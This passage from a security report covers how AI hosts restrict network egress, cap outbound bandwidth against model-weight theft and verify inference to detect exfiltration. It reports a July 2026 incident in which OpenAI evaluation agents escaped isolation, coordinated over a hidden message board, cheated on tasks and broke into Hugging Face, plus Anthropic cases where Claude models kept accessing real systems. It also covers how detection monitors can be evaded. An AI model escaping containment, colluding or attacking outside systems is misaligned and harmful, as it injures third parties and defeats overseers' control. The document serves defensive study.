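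Another control, AC-3(2), requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. Thiergart and colleagues want organizations to use it especially for operations on their most sensitive models. NIST advises caution in using it where safety depends on an immediate response, so a host could require two people to open a connection but let one person close it.

Some rules have to change while a workload is running. In *Avalon-M1*, a sandbox can have broad access while software prepares the task, then switches to stricter rules before the agent's first command. The host should also close any connections left over from the preparation. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy affects existing connections depends on the plugin.

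### Three policies and what they cost

The table compares invented policies for three common workloads. The delays are rough estimates.

| | Model serving customers | Training cluster | Sandbox for an agent that installs software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the weights there? | Yes | Yes | No, the model runs elsewhere |
| Permitted outbound connections | Key service and log server | Named storage areas and log server | One package store, read-only |
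| Name lookup | Internal names only | Internal names only | Internal names only |
| Main remaining way out | Answers to customers | Storage that other programs can read | A flaw in the package store |
| Lost function | No web search or outside tools on these machines | No new data or software from the internet during a run | Tasks that need other websites fail |
| Delay | Almost none per request | Hours or days to bring in new data | Seconds to start, plus time spent on workarounds |

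A chatbot can still offer web search under the first policy if the search runs on separate machines that don't hold the weights. Data can also leave in the chatbot's answers, so the machines that hold the weights need a bandwidth cap. The public-facing part of the service also needs to be separated from the rest of the host's network. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, guidance for cloud services that US agencies use, says traffic may not flow unrestricted from public components to internal networks.

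Thiergart and colleagues propose a much stricter version of the second policy. Outside data would first go to a staging area physically separate from internal systems, and would enter those systems only after automatic screening, with human review of anything suspicious. They would also ban interactive programming wherever software has direct access to the most sensitive weights. A researcher who found a small bug there would have to submit a fix for testing and signing instead of correcting it on the spot.

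The best evidence on lost function under the third policy comes from Davidovich and colleagues, who gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, with and without restrictions. The strictest setting combined an allowlist of 205 domains with read-only system files and no administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Agents rarely gave up early. In the two tasks the researchers studied most closely, almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code.

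The network rules probably caused only a small part of the lost success. On the 82 tasks that were solvable under the strictest setting, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing only the agents' administrator rights lowered it to 66.9%, so all the other restrictions, including the allowlist, accounted for the remaining 1.8 points. The allowlist alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible, since agents could usually get the same software from a permitted site. But the allowlist was generous, with 205 domains, and allowing only a single package store would presumably block more tasks. The study didn't measure how much security the restrictions provide.

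Yan and colleagues found that the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds when they added rules for inbound and outbound traffic. They also found that 11 of 500 correct solutions to programming tasks got a different test result when the sandbox had no outbound access. A developer who trains a model on such results would sometimes penalize it for correct work, so the developer needs to check each task under the network rules that will apply to it.

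A lower test score under restricted internet access is not always a drawback. *Arctic-SWE* cites a test in which the coding company Cursor restricted agents' internet access and hid the history of the software they were repairing. One model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Both restrictions removed ways to look up published solutions, so at least some of the lost points had probably come from copying.

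### What the host does and what the customer does

Rented cloud machines can usually connect to any destination by default, as described in AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* and Google Cloud's *Allow egress traffic using a global network firewall policy*. AWS says customers often keep this default because they don't want to break their applications and the risk seems less immediate.

| Feature | Default | What the customer has to do |
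|---|---|---|
| AWS security groups (firewalls for machines) | All outbound traffic allowed | Write an allowlist and test that applications still work |
| Google Cloud firewall | All outbound traffic allowed, at the lowest priority | Add a deny rule with a higher priority, and exceptions above it |
| AWS DNS Firewall | No filtering until the customer attaches rules | Write a list of names, attach it to the network and watch the logs |
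| Kubernetes network policies | All outbound traffic allowed | Install a plugin that enforces them, then write default deny and its exceptions |

Amazon's customers need more than one of these features to filter by domain name. DNS Firewall covers lookups through Amazon's resolver, and a separate product, AWS Network Firewall, covers names in other traffic, according to AWS's *Egress Controls with Amazon Route 53 DNS Resolver Firewall*. Once a customer has attached rules to DNS Firewall, the resolver blocks lookups by default if the firewall doesn't respond, according to AWS.

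The natural division is for the host to make the controls work and the customer to decide what they permit, since the customer knows which connections its software needs. The host has to keep customers' networks apart, enforce the rules at a point that workloads can't alter, and provide usable logs. The customer has to search for indirect paths through its own services, because the host may not know about those paths. The host has to do the same for the services it shares among customers.

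The host can write the whole policy for a managed service, but on a bare machine it can enforce rules only from outside, at a network switch or gateway. A developer that runs its own machines is also the host, and should give the two roles to different teams so that the people who want a connection don't also approve it.

DoD notes in its guide that a model can inherit protections from the infrastructure it runs on, and wants the model's developers to know which ones it inherits. Under the defaults in the table, a cloud's firewall doesn't block any outbound connections to unknown destinations, but a customer who sees that the cloud has a firewall may assume it does. A host that rents out AI chips could avoid this misunderstanding by starting new accounts with default deny and a short allowlist that the customer can extend.

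## Limiting how much data can leave

An allowlist doesn't stop a thief from sending out weights disguised as answers to customers. A bandwidth cap slows this down by limiting how much data can leave an environment in a given time, whatever the destination. It suits model weights because they are much larger than the text a model writes. A 500-word answer takes about 3 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is the size of about 330 million such answers.

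### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs depends on three quantities:

time to steal = size of the weights ÷ (cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

If a thief can use the whole cap on outbound data, stealing 1 TB of weights at 12 megabytes per second (MB/s) takes 10^12 ÷ (12 × 10^6) seconds, or about 23 hours. At 0.12 MB/s, it takes about 96 days. The theft takes ten times as long if the thief can use only a tenth of the cap, and a quarter as long if the thief first compresses the weights fourfold.

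| Cap | 1 TB | Compressed fourfold, to 250 GB | Compressed to 144 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MB/s | 23 hours | 6 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1.2 MB/s | 9.6 days | 2.4 days | 33 hours |
| 0.12 MB/s | 96 days | 24 days | 14 days |

The last column is based on *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary compression has to leave a model in a form that runs efficiently, but a thief doesn't need that and can repair the model later with some extra training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, and after repair it had lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. At that rate, a trillion parameters would fit into 144 GB.

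Brown and colleagues report 16-fold to 100-fold compression, but they start from 16 bits per parameter. The terabyte in the table already assumes eight, so the equivalent reductions from that size are half as large. The highest figures are also less certain. The researchers suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals rather than on a test of the repaired model. A host should probably plan for more than fourfold compression, though 100-fold is unproven for a frontier model.

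A cap on outbound data slows a theft, which gives the host more time to notice it, but without monitoring the cap only delays the loss. If the host has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days. With a hypothetical detection chance of 2% a day, a 96-day theft succeeds 14% of the time, a 24-day theft 62%, and a 14-day theft 75%. The formula may overstate the benefit of slowing a theft, since a thief who sends less data each day is presumably harder to detect.

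### From a forum post to Anthropic's limits

The idea reached AI developers partly through a February 2024 forum post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, in which Greenblatt (2024) asked whether a company's best model might send out less data in its whole commercial life than its weights contain. If so, the host could cap the total amount of data sent out as well as the rate, and a thief could never extract the full weights.

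He illustrated this with a guess about GPT-6, which was then two generations away. He assumed that its weights would take up 100 TB and that it would write a 100,000-token book for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. If the host could compress them to 0.1 bits each, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. But in a small experiment that accompanied the post, compression reached slightly less than 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights.

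Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about 60% that they would be a useful defence even if they did not guarantee this. He also thought the limits would be fairly easy to enforce. A cap needs only a simple device that counts bytes, so its designers can make a stronger case that it works than they could for a modern operating system. He suggested putting several independent meters on the outgoing cable and using a cable that physically cannot carry data faster than the permitted rate.

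Anthropic adopted the approach in May 2025 as one of more than 100 new security controls for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and, unlike most of the other controls, experimental. They weren't yet low enough to make theft very difficult for an attacker who had already compromised the company's systems, but Anthropic expected to lower them enough eventually. Setting the limits immediately helped staff detect intrusions, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why. The company thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

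The report doesn't give the size of the cap, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. It's also unclear how far the cap extends to the cloud companies that host Claude. Anthropic requires them to have equivalent security and lists examples such as audit logs and access approval, but not bandwidth limits. The protections also aren't designed to stop states that specifically target the company.

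There is little public evidence of similar caps at other developers. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires caps, and its contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and formerly from Google DeepMind. But according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### How low the cap can go

A cap below customers' normal traffic would interrupt the service. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. This is probably too low, because a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, not the 500 GB used in the calculation. With that corrected, the same assumptions give about 4 TB a day. A reader of the post used Google's published token counts to estimate 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, and estimated that current models'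 weights are also 1 to 10 TB.

These figures are rough, but they all suggest that a busy service could send out text equal in size to its model's weights in about a day. One terabyte a day is about 12 MB/s, the top row of the table. The strongest version of the 2024 proposal therefore looks unrealistic for a popular chatbot, because total traffic would exceed the size of the weights within the first week or so. The proposal still makes sense for a model with few users, such as one that a developer keeps for internal research.

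The host has to set the cap above average demand to leave room for peaks, and a thief can use the spare capacity without blocking customers. If average traffic is 12 MB/s and the cap is 24 MB/s, the thief can send 12 MB/s on average and finish in 23 hours. Another reader objected that a thief who used the whole cap would block every customer for a day, and somebody would notice. That is true if the cap exactly matches demand. The host can reduce the spare capacity by permitting short bursts while enforcing a daily total. It would also need an alarm for traffic that is high at unusual hours.

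Images, speech and video raise the cap much more than text does. Suppose a service has a million daily users.

| What each user receives in a day | Total for a million users |
|---|---|
| Ten pages of text, 30 KB | 30 GB |
| One image, 1 MB | 1 TB |
| 30 minutes of speech, 14 MB | 14 TB |

The usage figures come from Brown and colleagues, and the file sizes are rough assumptions. Sending a single image per user takes over 30 times as much bandwidth as sending all the text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests placing weak models on either side of the boundary to compress and restore images and sound. A host could also keep its speech and image generators on separate machines outside the boundary, so that the machines with the most valuable weights send only text. The generators' weights would then be less protected.

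The company's own work needs bandwidth too. Researchers run large batches of prompts and download the results, engineers collect server logs, and backups have to go to another building. Greenblatt proposes putting researchers' machines in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit, since much of their data never has to leave. A host can also keep a model's intermediate reasoning and discarded drafts on site.

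Moving the weights is the hardest case. A developer releasing a new model has to copy the weights to every site that will serve it, and at 1.2 MB/s each terabyte takes almost ten days. If staff lift the cap for the transfer, a thief who is already inside can wait until then to send the weights out. The host therefore needs a separate route for weights, such as an encrypted link that leads only to the receiving site, and at least two people should have to approve its use.

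Each extra site that holds a model also raises the total rate at which its weights can leave. A thief who controls ten sites, each with a cap of 1.2 MB/s, can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 23 hours. A host should therefore apply the formula to the combined cap of all the sites that the register lists for a model.

### Compressing the answers

If the host can compress the text it sends to customers, it can lower the cap without turning anyone away. The strong model runs in an inner data centre. A weaker model, whose loss the developer could accept, runs both there and in an outer data centre. The weaker model predicts each token of an answer. The inner centre sends just enough bits to identify the actual token, and the outer centre uses the same predictions to restore the text, which it passes to the customer.

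A token to which the weaker model gave probability p takes about −log2(p) bits to encode. A token given a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits, while one given a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The better the weaker model imitates the stronger one, the less data has to cross the boundary.

According to the 2026 post, which is based on the paper *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, standard compression software shrinks text to about a third of its size. A small language model shrank real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size, and adding adapters for particular subjects reduced this to about 10%. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day could then be limited to 100 GB a day, or about 1.2 MB/s, and stealing a terabyte would take about ten days instead of one.

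However, if a thief also compresses the weights, to 144 GB, the ten days become 33 hours and most of the gain disappears. The host also has to run a second model for every answer, which costs money and probably adds some delay.

The researchers also tried a far more extreme method, in which Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and then sends ten yes-or-no questions to the larger Claude Opus. Only the ten one-bit answers cross the boundary, whereas a typical Opus solution to a competition mathematics problem takes about 18,000 bits. With these answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems it had got wrong on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. According to the post, a theft that takes one day could take 250 days if the method always worked. It often fails, and the researchers say it isn't ready for use.

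### Checking the answers that leave

The host can also try to reduce the share of the cap that a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes how to do this by recomputing answers, much as a verifier does to confirm which model is running.

In their design, a gateway between the model's server and the customers logs every request, answer and random seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample and scores each token, and security staff investigate answers that differ too much from the recomputed ones. To test this, the researchers generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They calculated an upper limit on the information that an attacker could pass through without raising an alarm, whatever method the attacker used.

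For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limit was less than 0.5% of the traffic. With a terabyte of traffic a day, a thief who stayed below it would need more than 200 days to steal a terabyte, instead of one. Compressing the weights to 144 GB would cut this to about a month.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker may control the model's server and the customers' requests, but not the verification server or the log.
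- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the verifier will check.
- Every message that leaves is an answer to a logged request, and no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages.
- Nobody carries the weights out of the building.

The first of these may be the hardest to meet, since someone who can take over the model's servers may also be able to take over the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server on separate hardware or keeping it almost entirely disconnected. This server doesn't have to be fast, so the host can accept more inconvenience there than on the machines that serve customers.

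The paper is inconsistent about its false-alarm rate. The abstract puts it below 10^-2, or 1%, but the list of contributions puts it at 10^-2 percent, or 0.01%. In a sample of a million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. The paper leaves each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an investigation.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classifies as dangerous. For every model, this policy raised a false alarm within 250 answers on at least 98% of harmless answer streams. It also missed every attack by someone who didn't know the random seed. Warr works at Anthropic and co-wrote both papers.

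The replacement test gathers evidence over many answers. It first measures how often honest answers differ from the recomputed ones, then raises an alarm only if differences stay more frequent than that baseline rate. In theory, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. That guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same, so the host has to recalibrate the test after every change.

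The new test caught every attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It did much worse against attackers who knew the seed. For two of the four models, it caught all of these attacks at the highest leakage rate tested, but for the other two it caught almost none. With one of those two, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could leak 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers without being detected.

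This rate is still very slow for stealing weights. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take about 2.6 × 10^14 tokens to send. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, at 2 bytes per token, would need almost a year and a half to send that many, even if the thief controlled every answer. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent the theft of small secrets.

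### Weight enclaves and encrypted drives

The strictest published plan for capping outbound data is the Security Level 5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as a preliminary draft in March 2026. Level 5 is the highest on a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. It is meant to protect against a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The aim is for AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

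In the draft's weight enclaves, hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data. Software on a compromised machine can't raise the limit, so it holds even if nobody notices the attack. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. To move more data than the cap allows, staff have to put it on encrypted drives and carry them under guard.

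A courier who takes five hours to deliver a drive holding 1 TB moves data at an average of about 56 MB/s, more than 450 times the lowest cap in the table. This works well for delivering a finished model but badly for training one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange adjustments to the weights after every step, many thousands of times a day. The draft acknowledges that such training may prove infeasible, and offers only a speculative alternative in which sites exchange their results by courier once a day. Developers that spread training over several regions because no single site has enough electricity would be hit hardest.

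The standard would also have other drawbacks. Because the network around the enclaves has no outside connections, a developer couldn't run a public chatbot from it. The draft is mainly meant for companies whose best models do research internally. Buildings would have to meet rules based on those for US intelligence facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. Current AI chips lack some of the required protections, and new chips take years to develop.

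Researchers would lose some convenience as well. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or by sending out only summaries of results. An extreme option is to send out only a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside carry it out. All three options make it harder for people outside the enclave to see what the strong model did, which is a drawback if they want to monitor it for misbehaviour.

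Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how low the cap should be. They want each organization to set it according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The method assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't.

Most commercial hosts could adopt parts of this without the rest. For example, a cloud company could offer customers a hardware cap on outbound data from the machines that hold model weights, and leave other machines alone. A fixed cap also works when there is too much traffic to inspect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI data centres.

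### Thefts and attacks that need few bytes

A cap on outbound data protects only large files. Even at 0.12 MB/s, an attacker could send out a stolen password in a fraction of a second and 100 MB of source code in 14 minutes. Research secrets can be even smaller. Adapters are also vulnerable: according to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, stealing a private 100 MB adapter could take 2.4 hours from an environment that normally sends out 1 GB a day, or about a day if the traffic is compressed with the best lossless method.

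A thief may also prefer to use the model where it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The flaw remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them the key also worked for Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the flaw on the day it learned of it, after an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, so a cap on outbound data would have made no difference.

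The same is true when an AI agent attacks another company. The commands it sends may total only a few kilobytes, less than a single image, so any cap low enough to block them would also block normal work. The only measures that can help are restricting where the agent can connect and having someone notice the attack and stop it.

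## Detecting a breach and stopping the workload: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

When an agent's commands fit into a few kilobytes of ordinary traffic, the host has to notice the attack and stop the agent. OpenAI did this too late in July 2026. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a shared package service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later published a detailed timeline, so the incident is an unusually good test of how detection and shutdown work in practice.

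### From event to shutdown

After an agent makes a connection that its rules forbid, several things have to happen in order:

1. A system outside the agent's control logs the connection.
2. Software recognizes the log entry as suspicious and alerts a person.
3. That person does triage, which means working out which deployment is responsible and how serious the problem is.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the deployment decides whether to do so.
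5. Staff or software stop every copy involved.
6. The host notifies the people whose systems or data the agent reached.

The agent can continue until the fifth step is complete, so the delays add up. Suppose the alert takes 10 minutes, triage 20, the decision 30 and the shutdown 5. The agent then has 65 minutes, and an instant shutdown would save only 5 of them.

According to OpenAI, its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A host that reviews its logs once a day might not notice such an attack until it was over.

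### The test and the agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the incident for the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

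Many of the agents were trying to cheat on tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). According to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. A host could treat unsolved tasks as an early warning and watch those runs more closely or end them sooner.

The METR and Redwood review did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so most of the dates below come from OpenAI alone.

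### Where the time went

| Date (2026) | Event | Step that failed or was slow |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet without permission | Alert |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees instances of this | Triage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue | Decision |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an outage | Triage |
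| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | Decision |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | Alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | None |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the test at 17:37 | Decision or stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models may be responsible | Notice, because of the earlier delays |
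| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version of the research model | Stop |

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first unintended access and 11 days after the agents regained access. But staff had seen warning signs within days of the first access, and again 32 and 40 days after it. Logging seems to have worked reasonably well, since OpenAI could later date many of the agents' actions to the minute.

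OpenAI says that, despite the late-May sighting, the leaders responsible for the response in July were not aware of the agents' improvised message board or the significance of their communication. A register could have made the sighting easier to escalate. If an agent has internet access that its register entry does not permit, anyone can see that something is wrong without having to judge what the agent is trying to do.

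On 27 June, the responders did most of the triage correctly. They traced suspicious scanning of the internal network to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop the run, perhaps because an alert about hacking looked normal during a hacking test. A host can avoid this mistake by basing the decision on where the activity happens. An agent that attacks the host's own services instead of its assigned target is acting outside the test, whatever purpose the register lists for the run.

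The next alert came only after the agents' heavy traffic made the package service unavailable. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control over it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents found another way out.

The staff who approved the restart apparently didn't know that agents had been reaching the internet since May, so they repaired one service without questioning the whole arrangement. There had also been a new sign of trouble on 6 July, when the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it less than 12 hours after coming online.

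Another sign came on 9 July, when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI says it detected the breach on 19 July, so the blocked attempt evidently didn't lead to a response. Blocked connections are often harmless, because ordinary software often tries to fetch updates, but they deserve more attention when they come from a hacking test in which an agent has already broken into an internal service.

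OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, where the agents had the fewest safeguards.

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The company then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI's alert came almost six days later.

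When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A host that plans to use AI for triage should check beforehand that its model will process such logs.

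OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The two companies linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, after OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation.

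In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four services run by other companies in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other evaluations. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Some of them might never have known otherwise, because the agents had logged in with credentials already exposed on the internet.

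### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now limits outbound connections from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads also get two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. If the layers' weaknesses were unrelated, an agent with a 10% chance of getting through each layer would have a 1% chance of getting through both. But a second firewall adds little protection if both firewalls allow traffic to the same flawed service. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach.

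New detection tools look for signs such as unusual volumes of traffic. They might have helped in early July, when the agents used the package service heavily enough to overload it. They would be less useful for spotting the attack commands. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and is using its own models to test the isolation.

The most important changes may be the new time limits. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitoring flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

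If staff had met both of these limits after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have paused the test by 13:03 instead of beginning to stop it at 17:37. In the meantime, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of machines in its research infrastructure. The first of these steps came at 14:43, so the earlier pause would have prevented them all. The limits might also have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders knew that the alert was genuine.

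OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI tested the claim on an incident it had already studied in detail and used to improve its monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks or agents that reveal less in their reasoning. The claim also applies only to monitored runs. In August, OpenAI said it now required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

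As of August, OpenAI was still developing its company-wide tools to halt evaluations. It was also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if staff didn't respond to a page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations.

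These models were taking tests that involved Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, and didn't have to break out because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, so it mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The third model, an internal research model, had already broken in when it concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own.

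The earliest incidents date to April, but Anthropic didn't identify them until 24 July. That delay of at least 12 weeks is longer than OpenAI's 54 days. The logs existed, but nobody was monitoring them in real time. Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organizations on 27 July.

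A simple test of the connection before each run would probably have revealed the open internet access. Such a test would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about.

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. A host therefore can't assume that victims will raise the alarm as Hugging Face did. Many may find out only if the host notifies them.

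### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the agents carried out similar attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

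The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious these incidents were depends on what counts as losing control, which could include both an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that breaks into a company. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

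The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. But in its 21 July statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it.

OpenAI's technical report contains elements of both accounts. The company learned of an attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face's public disclosure, but found the agents through its own alert on 19 July. It then needed information from Hugging Face to confirm that the two cases were connected. The late-May sighting is probably more relevant to the claim that OpenAI missed warning signs, because some of its staff knew about unauthorized internet access weeks before either account begins.

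The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant. Eighty violations would cost each defendant only $200,000, though a court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter far more than the penalties.

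OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company as pointing to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which contradicts the allegation about the subpoenas. The published replies do not address the figure of 80. Anthropic's disclosure supports OpenAI's point that the problem extends beyond one company, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

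As of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported any later filings in the case. A coalition of 15 states is also pressing OpenAI to account for the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What a fast stop requires

Someone who is awake needs the authority to stop a workload. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the last at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California. If on-call staff have to find a manager or the test's owner first, the decision can easily take longer than any other step.

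OpenAI was willing to stop a model when the concern reached the right people. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's new incident rules are meant to make clear who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The power to approve a restart needs at least as much care as the power to stop a run, given what happened after 7 July.

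On-call staff will be more willing to stop a workload if they can reverse the decision. A host can first cut the workload's network access or pause it, which also preserves evidence. As an invented example, suppose a host runs 2,000 ten-hour evaluations a week, and false alarms pause ten of them for an hour each. It loses 10 of 20,000 hours, or 0.05%. Pausing a public service would be much more disruptive, so the host would need a higher threshold or a narrower response, such as blocking only the service's outbound connections.

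A cloud company also needs a contract that gives it the right to do this, because the workload belongs to a customer. The contract should name someone who can respond at any hour, and it should specify what the host may do if nobody answers.

The host then has to find every copy. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version that handled little traffic. If a register had recorded which model each version was derived from, responders could have searched for the whole family at once.

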